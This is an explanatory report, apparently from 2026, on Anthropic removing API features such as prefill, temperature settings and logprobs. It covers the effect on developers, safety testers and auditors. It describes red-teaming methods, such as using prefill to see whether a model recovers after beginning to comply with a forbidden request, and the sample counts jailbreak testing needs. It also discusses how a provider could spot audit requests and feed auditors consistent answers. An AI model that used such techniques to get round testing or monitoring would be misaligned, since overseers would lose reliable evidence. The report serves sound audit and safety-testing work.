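Much of the documented frustration in 2026 was about software that stopped working. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had removed prefill with "no deprecation period, just gone". The developer wrote a package that turns the old prefill into an instruction to start the answer the same way. This stops the error, but the model can fail to follow the instruction.

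Makers of developer tools had to adapt too. Agno reported silent failures and malformed requests when conversations ended with the assistant's turn, and changed its software to add a user message automatically. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the maker of Cursor, a code editor, acknowledged a bug in its own product, which was still sending a temperature that the new model rejected.

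Another developer, in the thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, wrote that the change "deserved a deprecation window, not a same-day hard cutover". Software that stayed on Opus 4.6 kept working, but developers who wanted to use the new model had to change their code first. Older models are also eventually retired. On 30 September, for example, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5.

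The same developer asked what could replace a temperature of 0 for work that needed nearly repeatable answers. New code can't fully restore that lost function. A few posts can't show how many customers had the same problem, but they do show that some developers had to rewrite working software even though they had no objection to the replacement features.

### Safety testers and auditors

Safety testers need much of what attackers need. To be 95% confident that a model answers one forbidden request less than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests, and testing that many this way would take about 476,000 attempts. This would cost about $4,800 at one cent per attempt, and the account would look like an attacker's to an automatic monitor.

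Closing settings saves testers some work. If every caller has to use a temperature of 1, testers don't need to repeat the whole test at other temperatures. But it also takes away tools for finding rare failures, such as logprobs, which can reveal a small chance that a model will agree to a request it should refuse, without thousands of attempts.

Prefill lets a tester check whether a model recovers after it has begun to agree. Without it, the tester has to keep sampling until the model begins to agree by itself. If that happens in 0.2% of answers, each example takes 500 attempts on average. Anthropic kept partial prefill for its own tests of Opus 4.6, so it could study this weakness with far fewer attempts than outside testers would need.

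#### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues more broadly that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers may miss failures that access to the model's parameters would reveal, and may be unable to explain the failures they do find. It also argues that auditors should see information about how the developer built and tested the model. By that standard, restoring a few API settings would help auditors only a little.

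Finlayson and colleagues show that an outsider could learn how a model has changed from token probabilities alone. If the probabilities change but the model's mathematical signature stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes as well, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. The one-token test can't distinguish these cases.

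The signature is less reliable for catching a stolen model. A match would be strong evidence, but a thief could change the signature by training the model a little further. OpenAI's 2024 restrictions also made the method much more expensive.

#### Vetted access

The main proposed remedy is for providers to give wider access to people whose identity and purpose they have checked, and keep the public API restricted. A known tester could then send thousands of forbidden requests without losing their account. The provider could also restore logprobs or prefill for the test without offering them to everyone.

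Anthropic's existing programmes do only part of this. When it released Opus 4.7 with filters for risky cyber requests, Anthropic invited security professionals to join its Cyber Verification Program for work such as vulnerability research and red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). The programme can also provide access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic describes what work the programme permits and which models it opens up, but doesn't present it as a way to regain access to closed settings.

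The External Researcher Access Program can restore some settings indirectly. Researchers can ask to keep using the retired Claude Opus 4.1, which predates the removals. They can use it to repeat old experiments, but not to test how a current model would behave with the same settings.

Vetting suits people who test a model for harmful answers, because they and the provider both want to find the failures. It works less well when the auditor is checking the provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and return consistent answers only to those. An approved auditor's account would make the requests easier to recognise, so a test for unannounced changes is more trustworthy when run from an ordinary customer's account.

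A provider could keep a narrow version of that test open to everyone by returning logprobs for one token on a short list of harmless prompts. A prompt containing only the letter "x" is enough for the test and of little use to a jailbreaker. But a provider that wanted to hide a change could store the old logprobs for every prompt on the list and keep returning them.
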